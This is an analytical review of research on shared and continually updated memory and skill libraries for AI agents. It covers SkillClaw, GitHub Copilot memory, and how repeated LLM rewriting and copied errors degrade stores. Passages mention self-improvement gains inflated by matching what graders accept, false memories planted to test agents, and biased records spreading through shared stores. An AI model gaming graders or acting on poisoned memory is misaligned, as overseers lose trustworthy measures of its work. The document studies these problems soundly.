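Almost all the progress came on the first day. The first 18 scored attempts lowered the score to 1.93, and the next 1,106 lowered it only to 1.90. The first 18 closed 61% of the gap to the trained model's score, and the later attempts together closed about 3% of what remained. The last recorded improvement was thousands of times smaller than the difference in score between running the same code on two types of hardware. The agents also chose every improvement using the same 200 texts, so some of the late gains may not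 hold for other texts.

One reason for the plateau is that the agents concentrated on one idea. After five days, more than a third of their contributions were variations on it. Zhang and colleagues added a display of neglected ideas to the server and told eight of the agents to consult it first. Within hours, one agent got a useful result from a part of the model that the leading solution had left switched off, and another added it to that solution. This improved the score slightly, but it still ended near 1.90. The run had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 13 agents working separately would have done worse.

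*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) suggests that late progress in such searches may come partly from tuning numbers. On maths problems, automatically tuning the numerical settings of one half-finished program often matched the best result of the whole run. Many of the late gains in the 12-day run also came from small edits with carefully tuned constants.

A plateau can also mean agents have nearly exhausted the problem as people set it up. On one of the maths problems Gideoni and colleagues studied, a complex editing system and two simple methods all stopped at the same bound, 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so the programs could search a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached a better bound of 0.3482.

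## Eight users improving one skill library, and evidence from products

The agents in CORAL and Agora all worked on one scored problem. People who use an AI assistant bring many different tasks, usually with no score, and their assistants can run into the same obstacles repeatedly. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tested a way to turn this ordinary use into shared skills. They simulated eight users for six days. Each user gave tasks to a copy of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that can use files, a web browser and a computer's command line. All the copies read one skill library, which the system revised every night.

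### From a day of sessions to a new skill

During the day, the system records each session in full, including tool calls and error messages, because most of the problems a skill needs to fix, such as a wrong argument format or a step in the wrong order, don't show in the final answer. At night, the system groups the sessions by the skill the agent used, with a separate group for sessions that used none.

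A language model then reads each group and decides whether to edit the skill, write a new one or change nothing. It is told to keep whatever the successful sessions relied on and change only what seems to have caused failures. Pooling should help because a skill that works for one user and fails for another probably has a gap that one user's sessions wouldn't reveal. But the comparison can't show whether agents would have done better without the skill, since every session in the group used it.

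Before anyone gets the new version, a validator runs it and the old version on relevant tasks from that day. A model then compares the results for success and reliability. If the new version does better, every user's agent has it the next morning; otherwise, the system stores it and users keep the old one. Qwen3-Max was the model used throughout, from carrying out the users' tasks to choosing between versions.

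### Six days of scores

The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 long assignments, such as negotiating a meeting time by email or turning a paper into a poster. Ma and colleagues report results for four of its six categories, which contain 38 of the tasks, and leave out productivity and coding.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
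|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% |
| Search | 22.73% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 34.55% | 34.55% | 34.55% |
| Creative | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% |
| Safety | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | 32.00% |

The average across the four categories rose from 28.1% to 37.2%. About two thirds of that gain came by day 2, and no category improved on day 6.

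None of these curves could have fallen, because the system changes the library only when a candidate beats the previous best result, and the table gives the score of the best library so far. Ma and colleagues conclude that the deployed skills don't degrade over time, but the method guarantees this only for the recorded score. A skill that won by luck would stay in the library with that score, even if users' results got worse.

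The table also reports a score of exactly 60.34% on five days in a row. Agents doing long tasks with real tools would almost never repeat a score like that, so the system must have carried the earlier score forward. The table therefore can't be the daily record of users' results that its caption describes.

### Two rises without a new skill

Ma and colleagues also list the validator's nightly decisions, which make a large part of the gain look doubtful. There were 24 decisions, one for each of four categories on each of six nights. In 19 cases the validator tested new or edited skills, and it accepted them in six, four of which came on the first night and none after the third. In the other five cases there was nothing new to test, so the validator reran the existing skills. Two of these reruns scored higher than before, and the log marks both as accepted, though the skills had not changed.

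Those two retests came just before the search rise on day 4 and the safety rise on day 5. They account for 4.55 of the 11.82 points gained on search (38%), all 8 points gained on safety, and none of the social or creative gains. Across the four categories, about a third of the improvement followed a night when nobody's skills changed.

Run-to-run variation could easily explain the search rise. Ding and colleagues ran four other models three times each, and the standard deviations for search ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points. The day-6 score is the best of up to six readings (the first day and five nights), and the best of six readings is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation for Qwen3-Max is 3.1 points, as it was for two of those models, taking the best of six would produce a rise of about 4 points without any learning.

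The safety rise is harder to dismiss, because the standard deviations were only 0.6 to 2.3 points and the validator had accepted changes to safety skills on each of the first three nights. Those changes could have helped without affecting the score until the retest. But the score stayed at exactly 24% after all three, and the category has only ten tasks, so one task going from 0% to 80% would produce the whole rise.

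The published standard deviations may also be too small. One of Ding and colleagues' tables shows GPT 5.4 averaging 69.0% on the social tasks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1, but another shows 87.6%, apparently under the same conditions. That 18.6-point difference is about three times the social gain in SkillClaw, which was 6.3 points.

Ma and colleagues describe the search gains as a progression from handling input files reliably to planning searches under constraints. The log doesn't support the claim about planning. The validator rejected the skill for planning searches, and the only search skill it accepted was an instruction to check that a file exists before opening it.

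### The gains on day 2

The rises on day 2 did follow new skills, so they are better evidence. But the skill behind the social gain was called "03_task6", and its description closely matches the sixth task in the benchmark's third category, which is to summarize updates from several departments. If the skill helped only with that task, the task's score rose by 38 points and the scores on the other five social tasks didn't change. In that case, the users benefited from practice on a task they would see again, which is useful if real users repeat tasks but isn't evidence of broader learning.

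The creative gain is the most convincing. It adds up to 112 points over 11 tasks, so at least two tasks must have improved. The new skill has the agent check its working folder, inputs and links before it starts, which would plausibly help with many tasks that involve video, images or PDFs. But a gain of this size may not require eight users' experience. When Ding and colleagues gave four other models the most downloaded skills for each category from a public skill hub, the models' creative scores rose by 6 to 16 points, compared with 10 for SkillClaw.

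Ma and colleagues didn't run the system with one user, or with eight users who each had a private library. They call the study a small-scale test and expect more users and more time to improve the results further. That may be true, but the validator rejected every new skill on the last three nights.

### Telling a better skill from a lucky one

Testing skills before sharing them is clearly worthwhile. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, GPT 5.4's score on social tasks fell from 87.6% to 39.1% when it had the most downloaded skills for that category. But one or two runs per task may not be enough to tell a good skill from a bad one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent trajectories on real software issues and found that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

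Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured how well such tests work. They generated 100 skills for command-line tasks and ran each one many times to measure its quality. Then they checked whether common selection methods could identify the better of two skills from one or two attempts per task. Choosing by score picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full trajectories picked it 45% to 49% of the time.

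Good skills existed, but the selection methods couldn't find them. In a similar set of 100, the best skill succeeded on 57.5% of new tasks, compared with an average of 49.2%. When Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated 16 complete runs of two self-improvement methods, the systems had recorded final gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the true changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. SkillClaw's average gain of 9.1 points is about as large as those recorded gains. These results come from one benchmark, though, and a fix for an obvious obstacle is much easier to detect than a slightly better strategy.

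One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test starts with a stake of 1. Each task that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each task that only the old version solves halves it. Tasks with the same result for both don't count. The system accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of accepting it is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

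ZayxShawn tried this on small models that edited their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. The betting test accepted almost no changes.

Gathering this much evidence takes many tasks. Even a perfect new skill needs eight wins to pass, because seven raise the stake only to 17, which is below the threshold. SkillClaw's social category has six tasks, so no social skill could have passed with one attempt at each. Repeated attempts would solve this, but each one takes several minutes and costs money, and the system would need them for every candidate every night.

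### Why missing procedures are the easiest thing to share

Ma and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, using three requests they wrote based on common failures in the main experiment. They measured success before and after one round of skill editing.

| Request | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract basic information | 21.7% | 69.6% | 47.8 |
| Work out deadlines | 41.1% | 48.0% | 6.9 |
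| Save a report | 28.3% | 100.0% | 71.7 |
| Average | 30.4% | 72.5% | 42.1 |

More than half of the total gain came from saving a report. The agent had failed because it didn't know a local requirement, such as the file's location or format. An agent can't deduce an arbitrary folder name, but a skill can state it in one sentence that is true for every user of that system. A written procedure helped much less with working out deadlines, which takes judgement about what a message means.

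In a similar example from SkillClaw, an agent that had to find action items in Slack messages kept trying the wrong network port, and the revised skill gave the right one. SkillClaw instructs the editing model to record ports, file paths and the quirks of particular tools, and to leave out general advice that the agent should already know.

Knowledge like this is valuable, but discovering the same port twice adds nothing. As in the coverage model, the gains come early, which may be why most of SkillClaw's accepted skills came on the first night.

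It can also inflate benchmark results. Zeng and colleagues examined large gains reported for earlier self-improvement methods and found that adding one sentence to the original agent typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Often the sentence specified the answer format the grader would accept. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A test like "save a report" doesn't show whether an agent has learned a company's filing rules, which are a real part of the job, or only a format the grader prefers.

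### Shared memory in GitHub Copilot

Unlike these experiments, products have real users. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a memory that several coding agents share. One agent writes code, another reviews it, and a third works in the command line. When an agent notices something likely to matter later, it saves a short fact with references to the lines of code that support it. For example, the reviewing agent might notice that a version number has to match in three files. If a developer later changes only one, any of the agents can point out the other two. Memories stay within one code repository, and GitHub (2026) announced that they expire after 28 days in the public preview.

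GitHub tested the memory by giving it to some users and not others. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on the reviewing agent's comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A p-value that low would take at least about 900 pull requests in each group for the first result and 18,000 rated comments in each for the second.

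The share of the coding agent's changes that were rejected or abandoned fell from 17% without memory to 10% with it. This seven-point difference is some of the best evidence that stored experience helps in practice, although a merged change isn't necessarily a good one. Because the comparison was with no memory, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing between agents. The coding agent might have done just as well with only its own notes.

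The test also can't confirm GitHub's claim that each interaction makes Copilot more effective, because it doesn't measure growth. In the notation used earlier, it measures P(*n*) − P(0) for whatever amount of experience the repositories held at the time. The gap could be seven points because memory reached its full value in the first week, or it could have been three points a month earlier and still be growing.

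Plotting the gap against the number of memories in each repository would be a first test, but busy repositories would have more memories and probably differ in other ways too. A better test would randomly limit how many memories the agents could read, so that similar repositories had stores of different sizes.

### A growth curve from user logs

Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* comes closer to showing a growth curve. The company's Genie product answers business users' plain-English questions about their data by writing database queries. Researchers gave an agent increasing numbers of past user conversations, after a language model had filtered out the unhelpful ones. The agent's score rose from 2.5% to over 50% after 62 records, compared with 33.0% for an agent given expert-written instructions.

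Most of the gain came at the beginning. The first batch of records also cut the average number of reasoning steps from about 19 to 4.3, where it stayed with later batches. A score of 2.5% suggests that the agent hardly knew where to look, and Databricks reports that it learned from the first batch which tables mattered and what users tended to want. The same kind of local knowledge helped most in SkillClaw, and it produced the same early jump.

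In a second experiment, the researchers used human-labelled examples from ten separate Genie workspaces. Scores on new questions rose more steadily, from near zero to 70%. Ten workspaces have more tables and conventions to learn than one, so scores would be expected to rise for longer simply because the agent had more to cover. Databricks asks whether an agent with thousands of users does better than an agent with one, but neither experiment varied the number of users. The company sells a database for storing agent memory, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

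Other companies publish only before-and-after figures. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and carries lessons from one agent to others. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that completion rates in its tests rose about sixfold. The earlier rate was therefore at most about 17%, so something was probably blocking the agents repeatedly. The lessons they remembered included workarounds for file types and particular tools. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors. Neither customer gives the number of tasks or any intermediate results.

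### One wrong entry, many readers

Sharing spreads mistakes as well as solutions. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a system that lets a team's agents read the same chat history, skills, documents and map of the code. New entries are private until someone chooses to share them, and skills go through a review first. The documentation explains who can read each entry and which version is current. But Kerner found no procedure for correcting a fact that other agents have already used, or for deciding between two agents whose memories disagree.

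Within hours of the launch, developers pointed out that a wrong fact would now reach every teammate's agent instead of one. Their concern was about the design, and nobody has measured how often this happens in Team Memory. But Databricks has seen a version of this problem in agents that cited incorrect notebooks from earlier runs and then reused the results with more confidence.

GitHub's agents check each memory just before using it. The agent opens the lines the memory cites and, if they contradict it, saves a corrected version. This is far easier than SkillClaw's nightly test, because checking whether a version number appears in three files takes a few seconds, while finding out whether a skill raises the success rate takes many runs. To test this, GitHub planted false memories in some repositories, and it reports that agents consistently caught and corrected them.

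Those false memories were easy to catch, though, because they contradicted the code and cited lines that were irrelevant or didn't exist. An agent would have more trouble catching a false memory that cites relevant code in support of a wrong conclusion. Advice about strategy, such as which kind of fix to try first, often has no line of code to check it against.

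## What happens when a model keeps rewriting the store

General advice is hard to check, but many systems have a model keep revising it as new experience comes in, on the assumption that each revision leaves the store at least as good as before. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption often fails. As a model kept revising its store, the store usually became more useful at first and then less useful, and some agents ended up doing worse than with no store. Mem0's scores fell in a similar way, but Mem0 stored facts from conversations, whereas these agents were learning how to do tasks.

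### Separating bad experience from bad rewriting

A store can become harmful because agents recorded bad experience or because a model mishandled good experience. To tell these apart, in their main tests Zhang and colleagues gave the consolidating model correct solutions or successful attempts, so bad experience couldn't explain a drop in performance. The agent also read the whole store before each test task, which ruled out failed searches.

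They turned the same trajectories into a store in three ways:

- In one pass over everything, the model reads all the trajectories together and writes its lessons once.
- In one pass per task type, it does this separately for each kind of task, and the store combines the results.
- In batch-by-batch updates, it reads a few trajectories along with the current store, revises the store, and moves on to the next few. An agent that learns on the job would normally work this way.

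On ALFWorld's simulated household chores, batch-by-batch updates scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass. One pass per task type did better than one pass over everything. All used the same trajectories, so the differences came from how the model processed them.

### Two curves that rise and then fall

ScienceWorld is a text game in which agents do simple experiments, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether a material conducts electricity. The model updated its store after every four trajectories. Scores peaked near step 20 and declined through step 100, regardless of the store's size limit. Some fell below the no-memory baseline.

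In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. With Agent Workflow Memory, its score fell from 0.64 when the workflows came from 8 examples to 0.20 when they came from 128. The agent also scored 0.20 with no memory, so the extra experience removed the entire benefit. A drop this large over 50 test purchases is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One WebShop store suggests a reason. The model had distilled 128 perfect purchases into eight workflows. One workflow was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no rule for when to stop. Deleting it raised the number of perfect purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini. Both models also turned fewer than half as many pages. Each version ran only once, so the gains in purchases are uncertain, but the drop in page turns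 is large.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, attributes the decline to "how much has been written", not to "any single bad write". The WebShop test and a run on ALFWorld suggest that a single bad entry can matter a lot. In the ALFWorld run, one update merged 50 entries into a single ten-step procedure, and three agents that had been solving 35 to 37 of 48 test chores then solved only 24 to 29.

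Starting with a good store didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons for ALFWorld, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. An agent running Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 chores with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 without memory. Two smaller Qwen models peaked at 35 after 20 updates, then fell to about their no-memory score of 15. By the end, more than half of the entries were instructions to switch on a desk lamp, which only 8 of the 48 chores required. This experiment can't separate the effect of repeated updates from that of a weak editor.

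### Failing puzzles the model had already solved

Zhang and colleagues chose 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out how one grid of coloured cells becomes another. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 without memory. They then had it build a store from them, with the correct solutions in view. When it updated the store after each puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% (10 of the 19) by the tenth round. With one-pass consolidation, accuracy stayed at 100% in their chart, although an appendix gives 18 out of 19.

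After ten passes in one such run, the store held only one entry, an instruction to find a large frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. GPT-5.4 followed this instruction on a new puzzle that only required erasing one colour, and produced an empty grid. It got none of the ten test grids right with the store and all ten right without it.

But the 100% baseline is probably too high. In a larger test, GPT-5.4 without memory solved an average of 58.5% of 33 puzzles per run, or about 19. The original 19 may just be the ones it solved in one run. If so, a second run without memory would have missed some of them, scoring roughly 84% judging by the variation between runs.

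Over ten repeats of the 19-puzzle test, one-pass consolidation averaged 70.0% and puzzle-by-puzzle updates averaged 55.8%. That gap is much larger than the noise, so repeated updating seems to cause damage. But one-pass consolidation also scored well below 84%, so it probably did some harm too.

The larger test also consisted of ten runs:

| 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
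|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After 1 epoch (pass) | 55.1% | 22 |
| After 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 |

The no-memory row has an advantage because the researchers chose the 33 puzzles for how often GPT-5.4 solved them without memory. That choice doesn't affect the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, so the fall is the best evidence here that further updates did harm.

The first epoch barely changed the average score, but the agent could no longer solve 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of ten runs. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The store apparently made some puzzles easier and kept the agent from solving others, which an average score can hide.

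### Agents in charge of their own memory

The fault may lie in fixed procedures that force a model to rewrite its lessons. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory over 400 steps using OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The agents could inspect, revise or delete any of it. The test set had 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step of peak | Step 400 |
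|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models peaked early and finished below their peaks. According to the paper's table caption, every model ended at or below its no-memory score, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it. GPT-5.5 had little to gain from memory, since its peak was only one puzzle above its starting score.

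The peak is the best of several noisy readings, so chance could explain much of the fall for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which lost six and five puzzles. Chance is a less likely explanation for GLM and DeepSeek, which lost 11 each. After 400 steps, the four models' average accuracy was three points lower than without memory, so the memory was roughly useless but not clearly harmful.

The same problem affects a wider comparison of seven memory systems. Each system fell from its peak in at least one setting, but this is weak evidence because a decline measured from the best score can't be negative. The size of the falls is more informative. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments, the average fall was 20 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 with Claude Sonnet 5. On WebShop, it was 13 and 3 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capability moves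 the peak but doesn't remove the decline. Judging by their numbers, a better model may also make the decline much smaller.

### How useful lessons go bad

Zhang and colleagues describe three mechanisms. In the first, the model groups the wrong experiences together. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule about which objects to change. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate after every puzzle, it wrote an entry about keeping the objects inside a frame, but added steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and copying its colour onto the object inside. Those steps came from two other families, and no puzzle combined them with the rule about frames.

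A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In a test of ExpeL, the top-rated insight was at first that, when a task requires examining one object with another, the agent should find both objects and then try using them together directly. After 200 updates, the entry in that position was "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to every task but is too general to help with any of them.

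The entry's score had meanwhile risen from 28 to 99. ExpeL raised the score whenever the model edited the entry and kept the old votes even when an edit replaced the idea, so most of the votes were for advice that later edits had replaced.

The third mechanism is overfitting, in which lessons fit the repeated cases too closely. When the model kept consolidating puzzles from one family, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of short lessons, produced overfitted lessons on ALFWorld. One lesson about heating an object was to put the hot mug straight into the cabinet, although other heating tasks use different objects and destinations.

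Agents trust these entries too much, so telling them to be sceptical helps. An automatic prompt search raised accuracy with a damaged store from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt told the agent to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. This makes a bad store less harmful, but an agent that has to work out the answer for itself gets little benefit from the store.

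### Which part of an update does the damage

When a model updates the store, it can lose information in the first summary, let old lessons bias how it reads new experience, or damage old entries while editing them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same examples one at a time but restricted what it could see or change. They then tested it on new puzzles from the same families.

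| What the model could do with the store | Accuracy after 400 examples |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They call in-place rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it alone recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first and last rows. Hiding the old entries added another 20 points, so bias from earlier lessons seems to have mattered at least as much. The first and last rows are averages over ten runs, but the scores in between appear to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, so the exact order of those middle scores is uncertain.

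Allowing deletion also helped in this test and in another with batches of eight examples. A store therefore doesn't have to keep everything, and removing a bad lesson may be safer than rewording it.

Even the worst method in the table did slightly better than no memory, which averaged 38.6%. The test puzzles were new, so a store that hurts the agent's performance on old puzzles may still help with new ones. Larger batches also helped. With 32 examples per update, accuracy was 56.2% after 100 examples, 50.4% after 200 and 59.0% after 400, with no clear decline. But that was only about a dozen updates, so a decline might have appeared later.

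Long prompts are an unlikely cause of the damage, mainly because the damaged stores were often short. Zhang and colleagues also tested this by adding unsolved puzzles to the prompt, and accuracy fell by less than four points between 99,000 and 790,000 tokens. Long prompts may still do some harm, since GPT-5.4 scored only 28.2% at 99,000 tokens, about ten points lower than in the main experiment without memory.

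*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that heavy compression discards useful experience. The IBM researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 290 lessons from its own attempts at AppWorld tasks. When the model condensed these into 12 general rules, success on new tasks rose by 2.9 points. When it merged only lessons that meant the same thing, leaving 191 guidelines, success rose by 9.5 points, from 79.8% to 89.3%. Of those guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson, the kind of detail a short summary leaves out.

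The model compiled each of these stores only once, so the experiment tests compression rather than repeated rewriting. It also shows that consolidation can work well when the model merges only close duplicates. More guidelines weren't better for every model, however. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 39.9% without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. The last two scores differ by seven tasks out of 168, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise.

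### Keeping the records instead

If rewriting does the damage, a simple alternative is to keep the records of past attempts and let the agent read them. Zhang and colleagues argue that any system that distils lessons should have to beat this control. They compared the two approaches four times on ALFWorld:

| What the agent read | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 51% |
| 16 records | 77% | 69% |
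| 32 records | 83% | 75% |
| 64 records | 89% | 80% |
| All records | 91% | 82% |
| ACE playbook | 75% | 60% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69% | 46% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (one document, rewritten after each task) | 57% | 48% |

With both models, the agent beat all three consolidating systems after reading only 16 records. Success kept rising as it read more, but by less per record. For GPT-5.4-mini, the first 16 records added 25 points, the next 16 added 6, and the next 32 added another 6.

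A model had summarised each attempt, so these stores didn't strictly hold raw trajectories. The comparison is between keeping attempts separate and combining lessons across them.

The advantage was less consistent on other benchmarks. On AppWorld, reading all the records raised success by 7 to 9 points for three models and lowered it by 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did better with ACE. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 59 with workflows and 53 with all the records, but the other two models did much better with records.

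Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found a similar advantage on held-out tasks, using three models and three benchmarks over ten rounds of updates. Averaging their nine results gives 40.6% for an agent without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons and 53.5% with stored trajectories. Storing both gave 49.3%, so adding the trajectories didn't undo the effect of weak lessons. A version that wrote lessons for each task and then discarded them did better still. But stored lessons still beat having no memory by eight points on average, so they can be worth keeping.

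Records work best when new tasks closely resemble old ones, as in ALFWorld, which has only a few types of chore. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that caused errors by copying exact commands from a record of a different kind of coding task. A general insight from the same source led to a solution. In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), raw trajectories raised success only from 52.2% to 53.4%, but abstracted insights did better. Details in the raw trajectories, such as file paths, probably interfered.

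Zhang and colleagues concede that raw records can't be the long-term answer, because they grow without limit and are hard to combine into something new. One of their tests suggests that adding records can stop helping well before space runs out. When they increased the number of solved puzzles in the prompt from 400 to 1,200, three models' scores each fell by about two points. None of the falls was statistically significant, but the extra 800 examples showed no sign of helping.

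One compromise is to consolidate the history but keep the original messages. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, built an agent that repeatedly condenses its history but can open any summary to recover the messages behind it. On StreamBench's diagnosis cases, the agent's running average accuracy was still rising after 300 tasks, though it may have kept rising after accuracy on new tasks had levelled off.

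ACE, which discards more, also did well in their tests, scoring 97.8% on ALFWorld and 91.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 78.4% and 66.9% for the same model without memory. Repeated consolidation therefore doesn't always lead to decline, and the outcome probably depends on the model and on how many updates it makes.

### From one writer to many

In all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a store receives a single stream of updates. A pool of identical agents taking turns works in almost the same way, as the ten copies of ExpeL showed, so the findings should apply to it fairly directly. Such a pool would also reach the decline sooner. If 100 agents each trigger an update after every task, the store will have been updated 400 times once each agent has done four tasks.

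A pool's tasks are also likely to be more varied, and mixing task types made stores deteriorate faster on ALFWorld. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a store that combined lessons from every task so far finished 203 points in total behind stores built for one task at a time, or about 14 points per task.

But a pool can collect a large batch of experience in a day, sort it by task type, and build new lessons from the original records in one pass. Consolidation worked best under roughly these conditions. SkillClaw already sorts each day's sessions by skill, though it then edits the existing skills instead of rebuilding them. The single-writer results are therefore a stronger argument against updating a shared store after every task than against having a shared store at all.

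They can't show what happens when writers disagree. *StateFuse* (2026) points out that when two agents record incompatible facts, many memory systems overwrite one and leave no sign of the conflict. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that stores that simply add every entry fill up with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, so a system needs to decide whether to merge, replace, set aside or reject each new entry. Both papers make arguments about design, and neither measures how often conflicts harm a real pool.

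Settling a disagreement by counting how many agents reached the same conclusion can mislead. In Jayaram and colleagues' store, many attempts had supported the lesson that an agent should stop fetching results once a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously solved. Copies of one model are likely to share such assumptions, so a thousand of them could all support the same wrong lesson.

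Better consolidation wouldn't fix experience that was biased from the start. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that biased records influenced later behaviour even with perfect consolidation, and even when only 20% of the memories were biased. But the effect of one type of bias disappeared in all 15 later runs, so the evidence is mixed.

A pool shared by different models also needs rules for who may edit what. GPT-5-nano's updates ruined most of the value of lessons that GPT-5.4 had written, and the same could happen in a shared store where every agent can rewrite every entry. Stronger models might also repair weaker models' mistakes, but none of these experiments had a strong model take over a store that a weak one had damaged.

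## How stored mistakes are copied and reproduced

Rewriting can ruin a store even when every attempt behind it was correct. In ordinary use some attempts are wrong, and an agent that reads a record of one may repeat the mistake. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using stores that kept only past tasks and the agent's output for each, so no model rewrote the records.

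The study used three agents running GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000 tasks), and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices from network data (1,200 tasks). For each new task, the agent read one to four of the most similar past tasks and their outputs.

### Copying, or solving similar tasks in similar ways?

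Xiong and colleagues measured how closely each new task resembled the retrieved one and how closely the new output resembled the stored one. For the patient-records agent, they compared the questions using embeddings and the code using a plagiarism detector. As the stores grew, the two similarities rose together. An agent that reads a very similar past case tends to produce a very similar output, which they call the experience-following property.

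The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy. Two nearly identical questions should have nearly identical answers, even if the agent works out each one independently. The measurements are also running averages, and any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate.

A second test on the driving agent is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues had the agent retrieve the same examples as before, but replaced the stored outputs with the true paths. Performance was better from the start, so the flawed outputs must have been making the agent worse. In another test, they added random errors to the starting examples and kept the agent from adding new examples. Performance dropped quickly, even though errors could not spread from one entry to the next.

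### How errors spread from entry to entry

When an agent stores everything, each copied error becomes another example for later agents to copy. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *a* after reading a correct record and *b* after reading a wrong one. If a share *s* of the records are correct, its success rate is *as* + *b*(1 − *s*). Storing everything pulls *s* towards the success rate itself, until the two are equal at

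*s* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

With invented values of 60% for *a* and 20% for *b*, success without a filter settles at 33%, even if the store began with only correct records. A filter that let in only right answers would keep success at 60%, and one that let in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would give 50%. The agent is equally capable in all three cases, so the differences come from the contents of its store.

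The real results follow this pattern on two of the three tasks. Each cell gives the success rate, with the final number of records in brackets:

| What the agent added | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Outputs a model approved | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
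| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

When agents stored everything, success stayed flat or fell during the run, and on two tasks it ended lower than with the small starting store. With the strictest filter, success kept rising. Xiong and colleagues saw the same trend in the driving agent with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Even a poor filter can help a lot. The model judge approved 1,781 of the agent's patient-records outputs, but the agent answered only about 750 of the questions correctly, so well over half of the approved outputs were wrong. The agent's success rate was still more than twice as high as with no filter. On the driving task, however, the agent did worse with the model judge than it did when it added nothing to memory.

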